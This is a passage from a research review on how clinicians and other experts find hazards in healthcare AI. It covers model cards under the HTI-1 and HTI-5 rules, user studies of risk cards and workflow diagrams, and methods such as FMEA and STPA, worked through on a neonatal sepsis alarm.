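Users might have had to look for the attributes, though. The rule called for a plain-language description, but HIMSS notes that the software could either display it or put it behind a link. The certification text, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), describes "a limited set of identified users" who choose which tools to activate. These people seem more likely to have studied the attributes than a nurse responding to an alarm.

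The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) made its first "Model Facts" label, which is written for clinicians, before the HTI-1 rule. It covered Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts sepsis. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* notes that the rule cited the label several times and that DIHI then updated it to meet the new requirements. In a letter to the regulator, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the required information to a nutrition label.

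The requirement is about to end. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that on 26 October 2026 ONC finalised HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that eliminates the AI model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, it also ends the developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removed only 14 and revised seven, but it still eliminated the model cards. Under the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the old requirement still formally applies in early December. Once it ends, a hospital can still ask a vendor for the same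 information, but the vendor will not need to supply it to keep its certification.

No published study appears to have recorded which hazards clinicians name after reading one of these labels. The main evidence on cards comes from studies of developers, compliance experts, designers and members of the public, and most of it concerns how well people use the information on a card.

### A shorter document and better emails

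*Impact Assessment Card* began with three focus groups of four people each. The participants were five AI developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public, recruited through a company mailing list and personal contacts. They read a report on a hypothetical system that uses security cameras to find crime hotspots, then each sketched a card. Across the sessions, they asked for information on the system's data, the accuracy of its models, its benefits, its risks and their mitigations, and where to report a problem.

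The researchers kept to phrases of at most 8 to 11 words when they turned the sketches into a card. A useful warning can fit within that limit, such as the 11-word "Physician treats a silent alarm as proof the baby is well." Brevity alone need not keep a hazard off a card, but someone has to think of the hazard first.

The researchers then tested the card online with 235 people in the United States. Each participant wrote two emails, one with the card and one with a longer report that covered the same content. One email was about a supermarket checkout that recognises faces, and the other was about a car park camera that reads number plates. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed it, to thank it or ask it to remove the system.

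| Participants | Email quality (out of 5), report | Email quality (out of 5), card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. Most people in each group also preferred it (58% of the developers, 58% of the compliance experts and 70% of the members of the public).

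Two of the paper's authors, who did not know which document each writer had used, scored the emails on how well they used the document's information to support a recommendation. A top score required varied arguments about, for example, risks, data, benefits and mitigations, each of which has its own place on the card. The five scoring criteria (context, recommendation, risks, mitigations and clarity) did not separate risks the writer had thought of from risks the writer had copied, so a high score reflects how well the writer communicated rather than whether they discovered hazards.

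The longer report might even do better in a search for hazards. One member of the public complained about its jargon and irrelevant information, such as the datasets used to train the models. That detail is of little use in writing an email about a supermarket checkout. With the sepsis alarm, however, a physician would learn from a description of the training data that it included no babies born after 32 weeks.

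### What developers wanted from a card

Rao and colleagues asked 16 AI developers what would make the risk section of a model card more useful. Each developer brought the card of a model they had recently used. They also had to decide whether to use a certain language model in a chatbot that answers questions about job applicants' CVs and helps filter them. The researchers revised their draft card after each round of sessions and stopped after five versions, when no important new problems came up.

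The developers wanted examples of real uses and the risks specific to those uses. One asked for "specific applications where it can potentially have the risks". They also wanted a clear layout, an indication of which risks mattered most, and advice on what to do about them.

Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG to meet these requests. It searches for the model cards and recorded AI incidents that best match a description of the model. A language model then rewrites the risks from these sources as short phrases, matches them to four likely uses and adds mitigations. A risk ranks higher if it applies to more of the uses, or if it has already caused harm in a recorded incident.

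This ranking could make it harder for domain experts to find risks specific to their field. The danger that a physician will be reassured by a silent sepsis alarm is specific to one use of one kind of model, and a newspaper is unlikely to have reported it, so it would probably rank near the bottom of the list, if it appeared at all. Rao and colleagues present the ranking as a simple first method and acknowledge that measuring the priority of risks is an open problem.

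The researchers first checked how many of the risks listed on popular model cards the tool could recover from other sources. With the settings they chose, it recovered 75% of them, but only 20% of the risks it produced matched one on the original card. They then examined ten models by hand and judged that most of the extra risks were relevant and had been left off the original cards. Popular model cards were therefore a poor standard for scoring the tool's output, which is also a concern for the storytelling study by Zhao and colleagues, since it used model cards for the same purpose.

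Next, 50 developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk sections of an ordinary model card while writing to a manager about a hiring tool. On a five-point scale, they gave RiskRAG 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and the ordinary card 3.40. Relevance to the task was one of the things developers in the design sessions had most wanted, but the difference between RiskRAG's 4.27 and the ordinary card's 4.04 was not statistically significant. The ordinary cards in this test had unusually full risk sections, though.

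The last study came closest to counting hazards. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals had to choose between two models for a media organisation. One task was to describe photographs for web pages, and the other was to produce subtitles. Participants made an initial choice, read either a RiskRAG report or the ordinary risk sections, and then explained their final decision. Three of the researchers counted the relevant risks and mitigations in each explanation and rated its quality.

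With RiskRAG, developers and designers named significantly more risks and wrote better explanations. The media professionals' explanations also improved on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues recruited media professionals because they were the main users of such systems, so they are the closest group in the study to domain experts. The evidence is therefore weakest for domain experts, although with only 37 media professionals, the study could have missed a modest effect.

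Even the significant results do not show that anyone discovered a hazard, because a participant could score by repeating a risk from the report. Before reading either document, everyone also saw a description of a real incident related to the task. In the photograph task, a model had labelled a Black couple as gorillas, and in the subtitle task, one had inserted violent language during long pauses in speech. A better test would leave some known hazards out of the report and measure how many of them people found.

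### Does a fuller report help?

Bogucka and colleagues developed their impact assessment template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They tested it on an app that monitors employees during meetings to improve the meetings. A researcher and a designer who had worked on the app provided the answers for the template, and two compliance experts then checked those answers for inconsistencies.

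Eight practitioners from the same company and five compliance experts read the finished report and a plainer version, which arranged most of the same content under different headings and left out the benefits. They rated both on 12 statements. The new template's average scores for completeness, breadth, adaptability to different uses and suitability for different roles ranged from 3.87 to 4.12 out of 5. Readers thought it was broader and more complete than the plainer version and found both easy to use.

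One of the statements was that the risks in the report were realistic. Readers who agreed were giving an opinion on risks that someone else had listed, much as the anticoagulation staff gave opinions when they rated their own workshops. The researchers did not ask the 13 readers to find missing risks. They also did not include employees who had been in a meeting with the app running, who might have noticed that colleagues spoke less freely or that the app mistook quiet people for bored ones.

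The layout of such a template may still affect what people notice. Bogucka and colleagues cite a classroom study in which students played different roles in an organisation and used three impact assessment templates. The template's design influenced how they perceived the risks and whom they held responsible for possible harm.

### How a card can mislead

An average can hide a failure that affects only some patients. A hospital might have 100 infected babies, 80 on its main ward and 20 in a unit with older monitors. If the model flags 42 on the main ward and 5 in the smaller unit, the card can truthfully report that it flags 47%, even though three-quarters of the infected babies in the smaller unit would get no early alarm. To address this problem, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that model cards report performance separately for different groups and conditions. But developers can do this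 only for groups they have thought of and have data on. The card in the email study gave one overall performance figure for each model. Because the systems were hypothetical, no participant could have known of a place where one of them failed.

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly et al., 2026) reports a related mistake by a tool that writes risk cards from published evidence. The researchers gave it a disguised description of a house-price forecasting system, based on the case of Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying division after inaccurate predictions. The tool found studies showing that such models can be highly accurate, and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk, even though the failure had already happened at Zillow.

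The same tool puts "no evidence for this risk" and "evidence against this risk" into one category. A reader could easily leave the risk off the list in either case, but Tirupathi and colleagues point out that a risk missing from the literature may be the most important one to flag.

A printed list of risks can also seem complete, and people often fail to notice how much a list or diagram leaves out. The studies of cards only hint at how strong this effect is. One developer in the email study suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture" because the card was so simple. *Impact Assessment Card* cites an earlier experiment in which people without expertise found longer model cards harder to understand, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading a short one. A long, well-organised list might therefore do more than a short one to stop people looking for other risks, though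 nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians.

In the RiskRAG study, developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading about its risks. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG than with the ordinary cards, but not significantly more. People can doubt their choice of model, however, without questioning whether the list of risks is complete. A physician who reads ten risks of the sepsis alarm might worry more about it and still not look for others.

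The most serious omission for domain experts is information about the work in which the model is used. Rao and colleagues added incident reports to their tool partly because model cards contain too little about harms that arise when people interact with AI. The template by Bogucka and colleagues has a heading for such harms, but it only helps if the person filling it in knows the work. During the design sessions, AI practitioners struggled to describe effects on anyone beyond the direct users. One compliance expert gave the example of a national system for estimating people's chances of finding work, which became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its documented limitations had included nothing similar.

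A hospital could reduce this problem by having ward staff help write the card, but a card has no natural place to describe the order of events or who is waiting for whom. If the card correctly states that a physician reviews every alarm, a nurse reading it would still have to remember for herself that one physician covers two wards at night and that the laboratory does not start on a blood culture until morning.

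## Does the type of workflow diagram change what experts notice?

A workflow diagram can show facts that a nurse using a card has to remember, such as a laboratory delay marked next to the step it holds up. But there is more than one way to draw the same work, and hospitals seem to choose mostly by habit. Colligan and colleagues believed that most healthcare improvement projects started with a diagram of the steps in order, and they knew of no research on whether a different type of diagram would lead staff to see different problems.

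### Steps in order, or goals within goals

A sequential workflow diagram shows the steps of a process in the order in which they happen, with arrows between them and a branch wherever somebody makes a decision. For the sepsis alarm, the steps might be:

1. The monitor records the baby's heart rate and blood oxygen.
2. The model turns the readings into a risk score.
3. If the score is high enough, the alarm alerts the physician. If not, the process returns to step 1.
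4. The physician examines the baby.
5. If an infection seems possible, the physician orders a blood culture and the laboratory tests the sample.
6. The physician diagnoses sepsis or decides that the baby is well.
7. If the diagnosis is sepsis, the physician prescribes antibiotics and a nurse gives them.

A hierarchical task analysis starts from the purpose of the work. The analyst writes down the main goal, divides it into the sub-goals that people have to achieve, and then divides those again. On paper it looks like a family tree, with the main goal at the top. As an outline, it might read:

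- Treat infected babies early and spare healthy ones the antibiotics
  - 1 Keep watch on the baby
    - 1.1 Keep the sensors attached
    - 1.2 Notice changes in colour, breathing or behaviour
    - 1.3 Respond to the alarm
  - 2 Decide whether the baby has an infection
    - 2.1 Examine the baby
    - 2.2 Order and interpret a blood culture
    - 2.3 Ask a colleague when the signs conflict
  - 3 Treat the infection
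    - 3.1 Prescribe and give antibiotics
    - 3.2 Stop them when the baby no longer needs them

The numbers are only labels. If the order matters, the analyst adds a note, such as "do 2.1 before 2.2".

When the alarm doesn't sound, the sequence shows only an arrow back to step 1, whereas the hierarchy lists noticing that a baby has changed colour as a separate task, next to responding to the alarm. A nurse looking at the hierarchy might therefore be more likely to ask whether staff will watch the babies less closely once they can rely on an alarm.

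Colligan and colleagues drew both kinds of diagram for the anticoagulation clinic. They interviewed two senior pharmacists twice each, had a third pharmacist talk them through the work, sat in on a training session and read the clinic's protocols. They found the hierarchical diagram easier to draw and revise. It could also include work with no fixed time, such as asking a colleague for help or teaching a patient about the drug. The sequential diagram showed timing better, but each new detail added branches and loops.

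They also found that information from written procedures fitted more easily into the hierarchy, while information from interviews and observation fitted more easily into the sequence. Procedures describe how managers want the work to go, so an analyst who relies on them could produce a neat hierarchy that doesn't match how the ward actually works.

### Seven people, two diagrams

To compare the diagrams fairly, Colligan and colleagues gave them the same content and number of steps. They then interviewed five pharmacists and two administrators from the clinic, none of whom had helped make the diagrams. The interviewer asked about safety and quality problems before showing either diagram. Each person then saw both diagrams, some starting with the sequence and others with the hierarchy, and circled the parts of the work that worried them.

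| Part of the clinic's work | Marks on the sequence | Marks on the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the patient list (administrative) | 0 | 2 |
| Invite the patient (administrative) | 0 | 1 |
| Schedule the patient (administrative) | 0 | 1 |
| Obtain the medical history (clinical) | 0 | 3 |
| Test the blood (clinical) | 3 | 1 |
| Decide the dose and how long to take it (clinical) | 4 | 2 |
| Conclude the appointment (clinical) | 1 | 1 |
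| Total | 8 | 11 |

The hierarchy seems to have spread people's attention more widely than the sequence did, which matters more than the difference in totals. Seven of the eight marks on the sequence were on the blood test and the dose, the most obviously dangerous moments in the clinic's work, compared with only three of the 11 on the hierarchy. People made about the same number of clinical marks on both diagrams (eight and seven), but they marked administrative work only on the hierarchy.

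This is weak evidence, though, because only seven people took part. Four of them made more marks on the hierarchy and three made more on the sequence. Only one person circled the same part of the work on both diagrams. Colligan and colleagues take such differences as a sign that layout affects what people see as risky, but nobody marked the same diagram twice, so we don't know how much a person's marks would have varied anyway. Some people may also have seen no need to repeat a concern, since the interviewer told them that both diagrams held the same information and did not ask them to mark the same concerns again. The sample was small because few people knew the service well enough to take part, and any study of a single ward or clinic is likely to have the same problem.

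The result was clearer in the interviews without a diagram, where people raised coordination problems that nobody marked on either diagram. The six people interviewed named between two and six problems each. Nine of these mentions concerned clinical work, two concerned administration and six concerned coordination with other services, such as getting information from family doctors and laboratories, or finding out what had happened to a patient in hospital. The diagrams had no obvious place for a coordination problem, as was also the case in the two workshops that later used the same task analysis.

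But the diagrams did help one person, who had named no problems in the open interview and then circled two on the hierarchy. All seven said they understood both diagrams, even though healthcare staff rarely use hierarchy diagrams. Five preferred the hierarchy for discussing a problem with a colleague.

### Which diagrams do staff prefer?

There are many other ways to draw the same work. Jun, Ward and colleagues (2009), in *Health care process modelling*, reduced the methods used in engineering and business to eight types. They drew all eight for each of three processes: discharging a patient from a ward, caring for diabetic patients at a family practice, and diagnosing prostate cancer. They then asked 29 clinical and non-clinical staff whether each diagram was easy to understand and whether it helped them understand and communicate how the care worked. The table gives the share who agreed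 and uses the sepsis alarm as the example.

| Type of diagram | What it would show of the sepsis alarm | Easy to understand | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The steps from alarm to antibiotics, in order | 97% | 89% |
| State transition diagram | The baby's changes of state, such as from "well" to "suspected infection" | 59% | 71% |
| Process content diagram (equivalent to a hierarchical task analysis) | Tasks grouped within larger tasks | 90% | 64% |
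| Swim lane diagram | The steps in order, with a separate lane for each role | 79% | 61% |
| Stakeholder diagram | Who belongs to the ward team, the laboratory and the management | 86% | 57% |
| Information diagram | The records and documents, and how they relate | 79% | 57% |
| Data flow diagram | Where readings, scores and test results go | 62% | 50% |
| Communication diagram | Who passes what to whom | 38% | 39% |

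Flowcharts came first on both questions, but 76% of the staff had used them before, and most said this familiarity had made them more favourable. Only 14% had used a communication diagram, which came last on both questions. Yet staff found it particularly helpful for understanding how departments and teams interact. The anticoagulation clinic had problems in those interactions that neither of its diagrams showed. If a hospital chose diagrams by their popularity with staff, it would probably drop the communication diagram, even though that type is the most likely to reveal such problems.

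Jun and colleagues recommend starting with familiar diagrams and then adding others for particular problems. For example, a team worried about who does what could turn its flowchart into a swim lane diagram. *The algorithm journey map*, which describes a way of introducing AI tools into healthcare, uses swim lanes for the period before a tool goes live. A reader of a swim lane diagram of the sepsis alarm could see at once whether the new tasks were all in the nurse's lane.

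Participants in a smaller study favoured a different type of diagram. *Evaluation of system mapping approaches in identifying patient safety risks* (2018) describes interviews with eight clinicians, managers and administrative staff at a new service for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in Cambridge and Peterborough. They judged how useful six types of diagram would be for finding risks to patients. They rated the system diagram most useful overall, but preferred different diagrams for different sources of risk.

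Both studies measured opinions, and neither counted the hazards that staff found with each diagram. In a follow-up at the same service, *Evaluating inputs of failure modes and effects analysis* (2019), three stakeholders used the system diagram in a failure mode and effects analysis. The diagram helped them cover the whole system, but following the process it laid out held them back from imagining new risks. The diagram that staff had rated most useful for finding risks therefore also seems to have narrowed their search, although a study of three people with no comparison group can't confirm this.

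### A diagram of how developers build the system

AI companies have tried diagrams too, but mostly to help their own teams. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a web tool in which a developer plans an AI system as linked blocks. Each block covers one stage of development, such as defining the task, preparing the data or testing the model. Less technical colleagues then go through the blocks, using a checklist question for each stage, and note design choices that could cause harm. In the full version, they can also ask a language model to play people the system might affect.

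The test involved six teams of three strangers from industry, each made up of a developer, a product manager and a designer. Each developer wrote three plans for systems based on real AI incidents. The manager and the designer then reviewed the plans separately, spending about 15 minutes on each. They reviewed one plan with the full tool, another with a version that lacked the simulated people, and the third with a Google document containing a table for identifying harms.

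Reviewers found an average of 5.6 harms with the full tool and 1.9 with the document. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool reviewers had used to find each one. They rated those found with the full tool as more likely to occur, but not as more severe. The scenarios came from real incidents, so the researchers could have checked whether reviewers foresaw what had happened, but they reported only the number of harms and the ratings.

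The increase cannot be attributed to the blocks alone, because the full tool also had the checklist and the simulated people. Eight of the 12 reviewers credited the improvement mainly to the simulated people.

None of the participants was a domain expert in the sense used here. The blocks also describe how developers make a system rather than the work it will enter. A physician looking at such a diagram of the sepsis alarm could question the choice of training data, but would find no block for the night shift. Wu and colleagues designed the tool to pass knowledge from developers to their less technical coworkers, and name the reverse as future research.

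### Where the drawing stops

Anyone who draws a workflow has to decide where it begins and ends. Colligan and colleagues began theirs when a patient entered the clinic's care and ended it when the patient left, which left out the family doctor, the hospital ward and the patient's life at home. They concluded that a team should look at incident reports and interview clinicians before setting the boundary, and move it if the risks turn out to lie elsewhere.

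For the sepsis alarm, Rismani and colleagues drew separate boundaries around data collection and processing, model development, and use on the ward. They placed each boundary where the people involved had some control. A hazard can begin inside one boundary and cause a loss inside another, for instance if the data team picks the wrong clinical variables and a physician later trusts the resulting score. Three separate drawings can make that path harder to see, although Rismani and colleagues argue that the links between the drawings keep it visible.

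Drawing the boundary around what people control is practical, because a hospital can only change what it has some power over, but it can leave out hazards that are dangerous because nobody controls them. In *Risk*, a guide to public disputes over hazards, Fischhoff points out that nobody may be responsible for some aspects of a hazard. For example, if a train with military cargo derails near a reservoir, no one may be able to settle which authority is in charge. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in a ward. If a baby moves to another hospital while the laboratory is still testing a blood sample, each hospital may expect the other to follow up the result. If each hospital draws only its own workflow, both diagrams could leave the result out.

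A diagram can avoid this problem by following a thing instead of a department. Fischhoff describes diagrams that track a toxic substance from its source to where it ends up, and he warns against confusing where it is supposed to go with where it actually goes. Researchers who tracked mercury this way concluded that pollution controls had replaced a few big polluters with many small ones without reducing the total released. A hospital could track a blood sample, or the news that an alarm has sounded, in the same way.

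Other diagrams follow the patient. *First do no harm* suggests that a map of a preterm birth could start when the midwives recognise it and continue through the birth and resuscitation to the newborn unit. In *Safer Type 1 Diabetes Care at Home*, parents, clinicians and researchers mapped the care of children with diabetes outside the hospital by surveying parents and observing how families gave the medication.

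Diagram types also differ in how they set the level of detail. Hierarchical task analysis has a rule for when to stop dividing a goal into smaller tasks. For the sepsis alarm, an analyst might stop once a mistake in a task could no longer hurt the baby. Flow diagrams have no such rule, so one part of the work can end up with far more boxes than another. Colligan and colleagues warn that this imbalance could bias later improvements.

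Some experimental evidence supports their concern. *Fault Trees*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, describes experiments with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. People judged a cause to be more important when it was shown as two branches instead of one. If a workflow diagram shows the blood culture as five boxes and the nurse's response to the alarm as one, experts may well worry more about the laboratory just because it has more boxes.

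One remedy is to sketch the whole process before adding detail. In *Application of Process Mapping to catalyze integration of HIV services*, research teams first met the managers of cancer and HIV clinics to draw a broad map of the services. They then made detailed maps and checked them with the people who provided care.

### Do experts notice a missing branch?

The same series of experiments tested what happens when a diagram leaves out something important. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe showing people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

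Other people saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved those failures into "all other problems". For example, students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems, so removing the first three branches should have raised "all other problems" to 46.8%.

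| Who took part | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had fully allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

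The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but still gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems too harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing failures into "all other problems", compared with about a sixth for the students. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, although they too failed to adjust completely.

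In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete workflow diagram might likewise hide particular hazards and make the system seem safer overall.

Participants in the fault-tree experiment estimated the shares of known causes rather than naming hazards, and nobody appears to have repeated it with clinicians and a workflow diagram. The effect could be weaker there, because a nurse looking for hazards can name one that the diagram lacks. But it could also be stronger. Participants were warned that the fault tree's main categories probably did not cover everything, and the tree had a branch for missing causes, which workflow diagrams rarely have. The mechanics had also seen many cars that would not start, whereas staff on a ward with a new alarm have no such experience with it.

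### When staff correct the diagram or draw it themselves

Experts can correct a diagram that is wrong. Colligan and colleagues invited the clinic's staff to do so, and two pharmacists noticed a missing step, which reflected a difference at one of the clinic's locations. They marked where it belonged on both diagrams. The other five people said the diagrams matched the system as they knew it. Several of the seven had complained earlier in the interview about getting information from other services, but Colligan and colleagues don't mention anyone asking to add those services to the diagrams. People may be good at spotting a missing step in their own work but poor at questioning the diagram's boundaries.

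Workflow diagrams are even harder to correct when the AI system is not yet in use. A nurse can check a diagram of her current work against what she does. If the diagram includes an alarm that nobody on the ward has acted on yet, she can check the steps that already exist, such as taking the blood sample, but has to guess at the rest.

Drawing the diagram together might matter more than its type, because a finished diagram from head office could hide gaps in people's knowledge and differences between departments. *Establishing Self-Harm Registers* describes a team that included clinicians and researchers from India and the UK. At its first meetings, the team thought it understood how a hospital handled its patients. When the members drew the process, they realised they didn't know which record systems would identify the patients they needed. Two senior members then visited the hospital and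 found that its clinicians understood only the processes they dealt with directly, and that departments did not all work the same way.

Drawing a diagram together can also bring in people whom colleagues seldom consult. *Delivering the WISE (Whole Systems Informing Self-Management Engagement) training package* describes an exercise in which the staff of two primary care practices mapped a patient's path from reception onwards. At one practice, an observer saw staff become aware of colleagues' responsibilities that had gone unnoticed. Receptionists used the exercise to explain to practitioners the demands they faced at reception. On a neonatal ward, a laboratory technician might similarly explain what happens to a sample that arrives at midnight.

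Martins, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and mitigating the risks of patient harm*, describe a longer exercise at a hospital in São Paulo. Thirteen physicians, nurses and physiotherapists mapped how patients move from the operating room to intensive care, using coloured cards that made the steps easy to rearrange. They then listed 12 possible failures with 36 causes. One failure was missing or incomplete information when one team handed a patient to another. The anticoagulation clinic's diagrams had nowhere to show this kind of problem, whereas the São Paulo map covered the handover itself, and staff from both sides of it took part.

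Afterwards, the participants said they could see the whole process and understood the difficulties of other teams. But no other group worked from a ready-made map, so we can't tell how much of this came from drawing the map themselves. The participants also had eight hours of training, and the meetings took 32 hours in all. In their systematic review *Process mapping in healthcare*, Antonacci, Lennox and colleagues (2021) note that there is little research on how healthcare organisations use such maps. A hospital that cannot spare 13 people for 32 hours could at least copy the order of Colligan's interviews, asking staff what worries them before showing them a diagram.

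## What do structured questions add to a diagram?

Participants in the SWIFT and HFMEA workshops at the anticoagulation clinic listed far more problems than the seven people who only circled parts of the same hierarchical diagram. The comparison is rough, because one circle can stand for several hazards and the workshop groups had hours to talk. But it suggests that what people find in a diagram depends a good deal on the questions they ask about it.

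Engineers who look for hazards usually pair a diagram with a procedure. A team asks the same questions about each part of the diagram and records the answers. Structured methods of finding hazards before an accident are called prospective hazard analyses, and five common ones are FMEA, SWIFT, SHERPA, HAZOP and STPA.

### Five ways to question one step

Suppose a ward team is analysing the step where the physician orders a blood culture. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists every way the step could fail, with causes and effects, and gives each failure a risk priority number, which is the product of its scores for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection. One possible failure is that the physician doesn't order the culture because the last two alarms were false. The team might score this 4, 9 and 5, which gives 180. The ward could then ask a nurse to check at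 each handover that somebody has acted on every alarm. That would make the failure easier to detect, and lowering the detection score to 2 would reduce the number to 72.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, worked through their own example, in which an AI system looks for tumours in a scan and a physician interprets the result. They recommend ignoring existing safeguards in the first round so that these do not bias the scores. The highest number in their table, 240, was for wrong output from an unreliable model. It comes from multiplying 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and the maximum of 10 for detection. They chose these scores assuming that the user knows nothing about how robust the model is and so has to expect the worst. A hospital could therefore lower the number just by getting a better system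 card, without making the model any safer. They also draw a fault tree to show where a single failure is enough to cause harm.

In the looser Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), a facilitator uses a list of broad prompts to ask "what if" and "how could" questions about a larger part of the work, and the group discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The questions don't have to be about a failure in any one step, so problems that involve the whole ward can come up more easily. But the results depend more on the facilitator's imagination.

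The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) requires a hierarchical task analysis. In the version that Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022), in *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, used, the team classes each of the smallest tasks as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each class has its own list of possible errors, 24 in all. For every error that could really happen, the team:

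1. describes the consequence;
2. looks for a later step at which somebody could put the error right;
3. rates its probability and its criticality as low, medium or high;
4. proposes a remedy.

How the team classes a step can determine which errors it finds. The list for actions includes mistiming, but the list for communications contains only missing, wrong and incomplete information. If the team classes the order for a blood culture as a communication with the laboratory, the list will not prompt anyone to ask whether the order comes too late.

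Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) come from the chemical industry. Engineers state what should happen in each part of a plant, then apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to suggest what could happen instead. For example, applying "more" to the flow into a tank might make them think of an overflow. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software. Its five guide words are omission, commission (something happens when it should not), early, late and value (the content is wrong).

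In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first lists the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a control diagram, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback returns. An instruction, such as an order for a blood culture, is a control action. The analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, or to give it too early or too late. For a continuing action, such as a course of antibiotics, the analyst also asks about stopping too soon or going on too long. The answer has to include the circumstances, because leaving out a blood culture is harmless if the baby is well. Finally, the analyst works out why somebody might take the unsafe action, and the reason is often what that person believes at the time.

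| Method | A question about the blood culture | A problem it could bring up |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How could this step fail, and would anyone notice? | After two false alarms, the physician does not order a culture, and nobody notices until the morning |
| SWIFT | What if two babies set off the alarm at once? | The only physician on duty examines one baby while the other waits |
| SHERPA | Could the physician carry out this action on the wrong object? | The physician orders the culture for the wrong twin |
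| HAZOP | What if the order comes early? | The blood contains too few bacteria to grow, and the negative result reassures everyone |
| STPA | When would it be unsafe not to order a culture, and why might the physician not order one? | The alarm is silent, so the physician believes that an infected baby is well |

A thoughtful team could find any of these problems with any of the methods. The table only shows which problems each set of questions leads to most directly. The silent alarm is probably the hardest to find by going through a workflow diagram step by step, because it appears there only as an arrow back to the monitor.

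### The sepsis alarm as a system of control

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis alarm. One analyst led the work, using published articles and conversations with two people who had helped build the system. Two advisers commented on drafts. The write-up does not name a physician or nurse as an analyst.

For the alarm's use on the ward, they listed five losses (life or health, time, reputation, privacy and quality) and three hazards: the physician misunderstands the model's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. A grid shows which hazards could lead to which losses. None of these hazards leads to a loss of privacy, which they connect only with the model's training data and evaluation. A gap like this can be useful because a reader can ask whether the analyst missed something, such as a screen that shows one baby's risk score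 to another baby's visitors.

In a control diagram, whoever has more authority stands higher. Arrows pointing down are control actions, arrows pointing up are feedback, and sideways arrows are information that passes between people who work together. Rismani and colleagues drew two versions for the ward, because the alarm's position depends on the hospital's rules:

- If the physician is free to ignore the alarm, the physician stands at the top and the alarm is feedback, like a reading on a monitor. The diagram has two control actions: ordering a blood culture, and diagnosing and treating the baby.
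- If the hospital requires the physician to respond, the warning system stands above the physician, and the alarm becomes a third control action.

The dangers depend on whether the physician has to respond to the alarm. A physician who is free to ignore it may dismiss a correct alarm. If the physician has to respond, a false alarm could lead to a blood test for a baby who is plainly well, and whoever sets the alarm's threshold partly decides which babies get tested. A workflow diagram could easily look the same in both cases, with an arrow from the alarm to the physician.

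Rismani and colleagues listed 12 unsafe control actions for the ward, covering all three control actions. The warning system, for example, could fail to raise an alarm, raise a false one, raise one late or raise too many. They then looked for causes. In one scenario, a physician assumes that the risk is low because no alarm has sounded, and so acts too late. They identified this danger on paper, before anyone on the ward had acted on the system's predictions. They also examined how the developers built the model, and warned that a simulation could mislead if it assumed ideal data or a fixed response from clinicians.

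Neither version of the diagram includes the nurse or the parents. Rismani and colleagues' guideline for other analysts recommends starting with only three or four boxes and adding detail later, so this was a reasonable first draft. But the questions in STPA come from the arrows, so a person who is missing from the diagram prompts no questions. If the nurse were there, the analyst would have to consider her giving the antibiotics late or to the wrong baby. She would also need a feedback arrow to the physician. A mother's warning might have to pass along two arrows, from mother to nurse and from nurse to physician, and could get lost on either.

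### What pharmacists and physicians contributed

Ashour and colleagues had seven community pharmacists in England use such a method to analyse how they dispense medicines, although this work involved no AI. The pharmacists had between 8 and 38 years of experience. A researcher who was also a pharmacist first spent 12 hours observing at three pharmacies and drafted a task analysis, which the seven then corrected. After some training, the pharmacists applied SHERPA to the corrected analysis in three focus groups.

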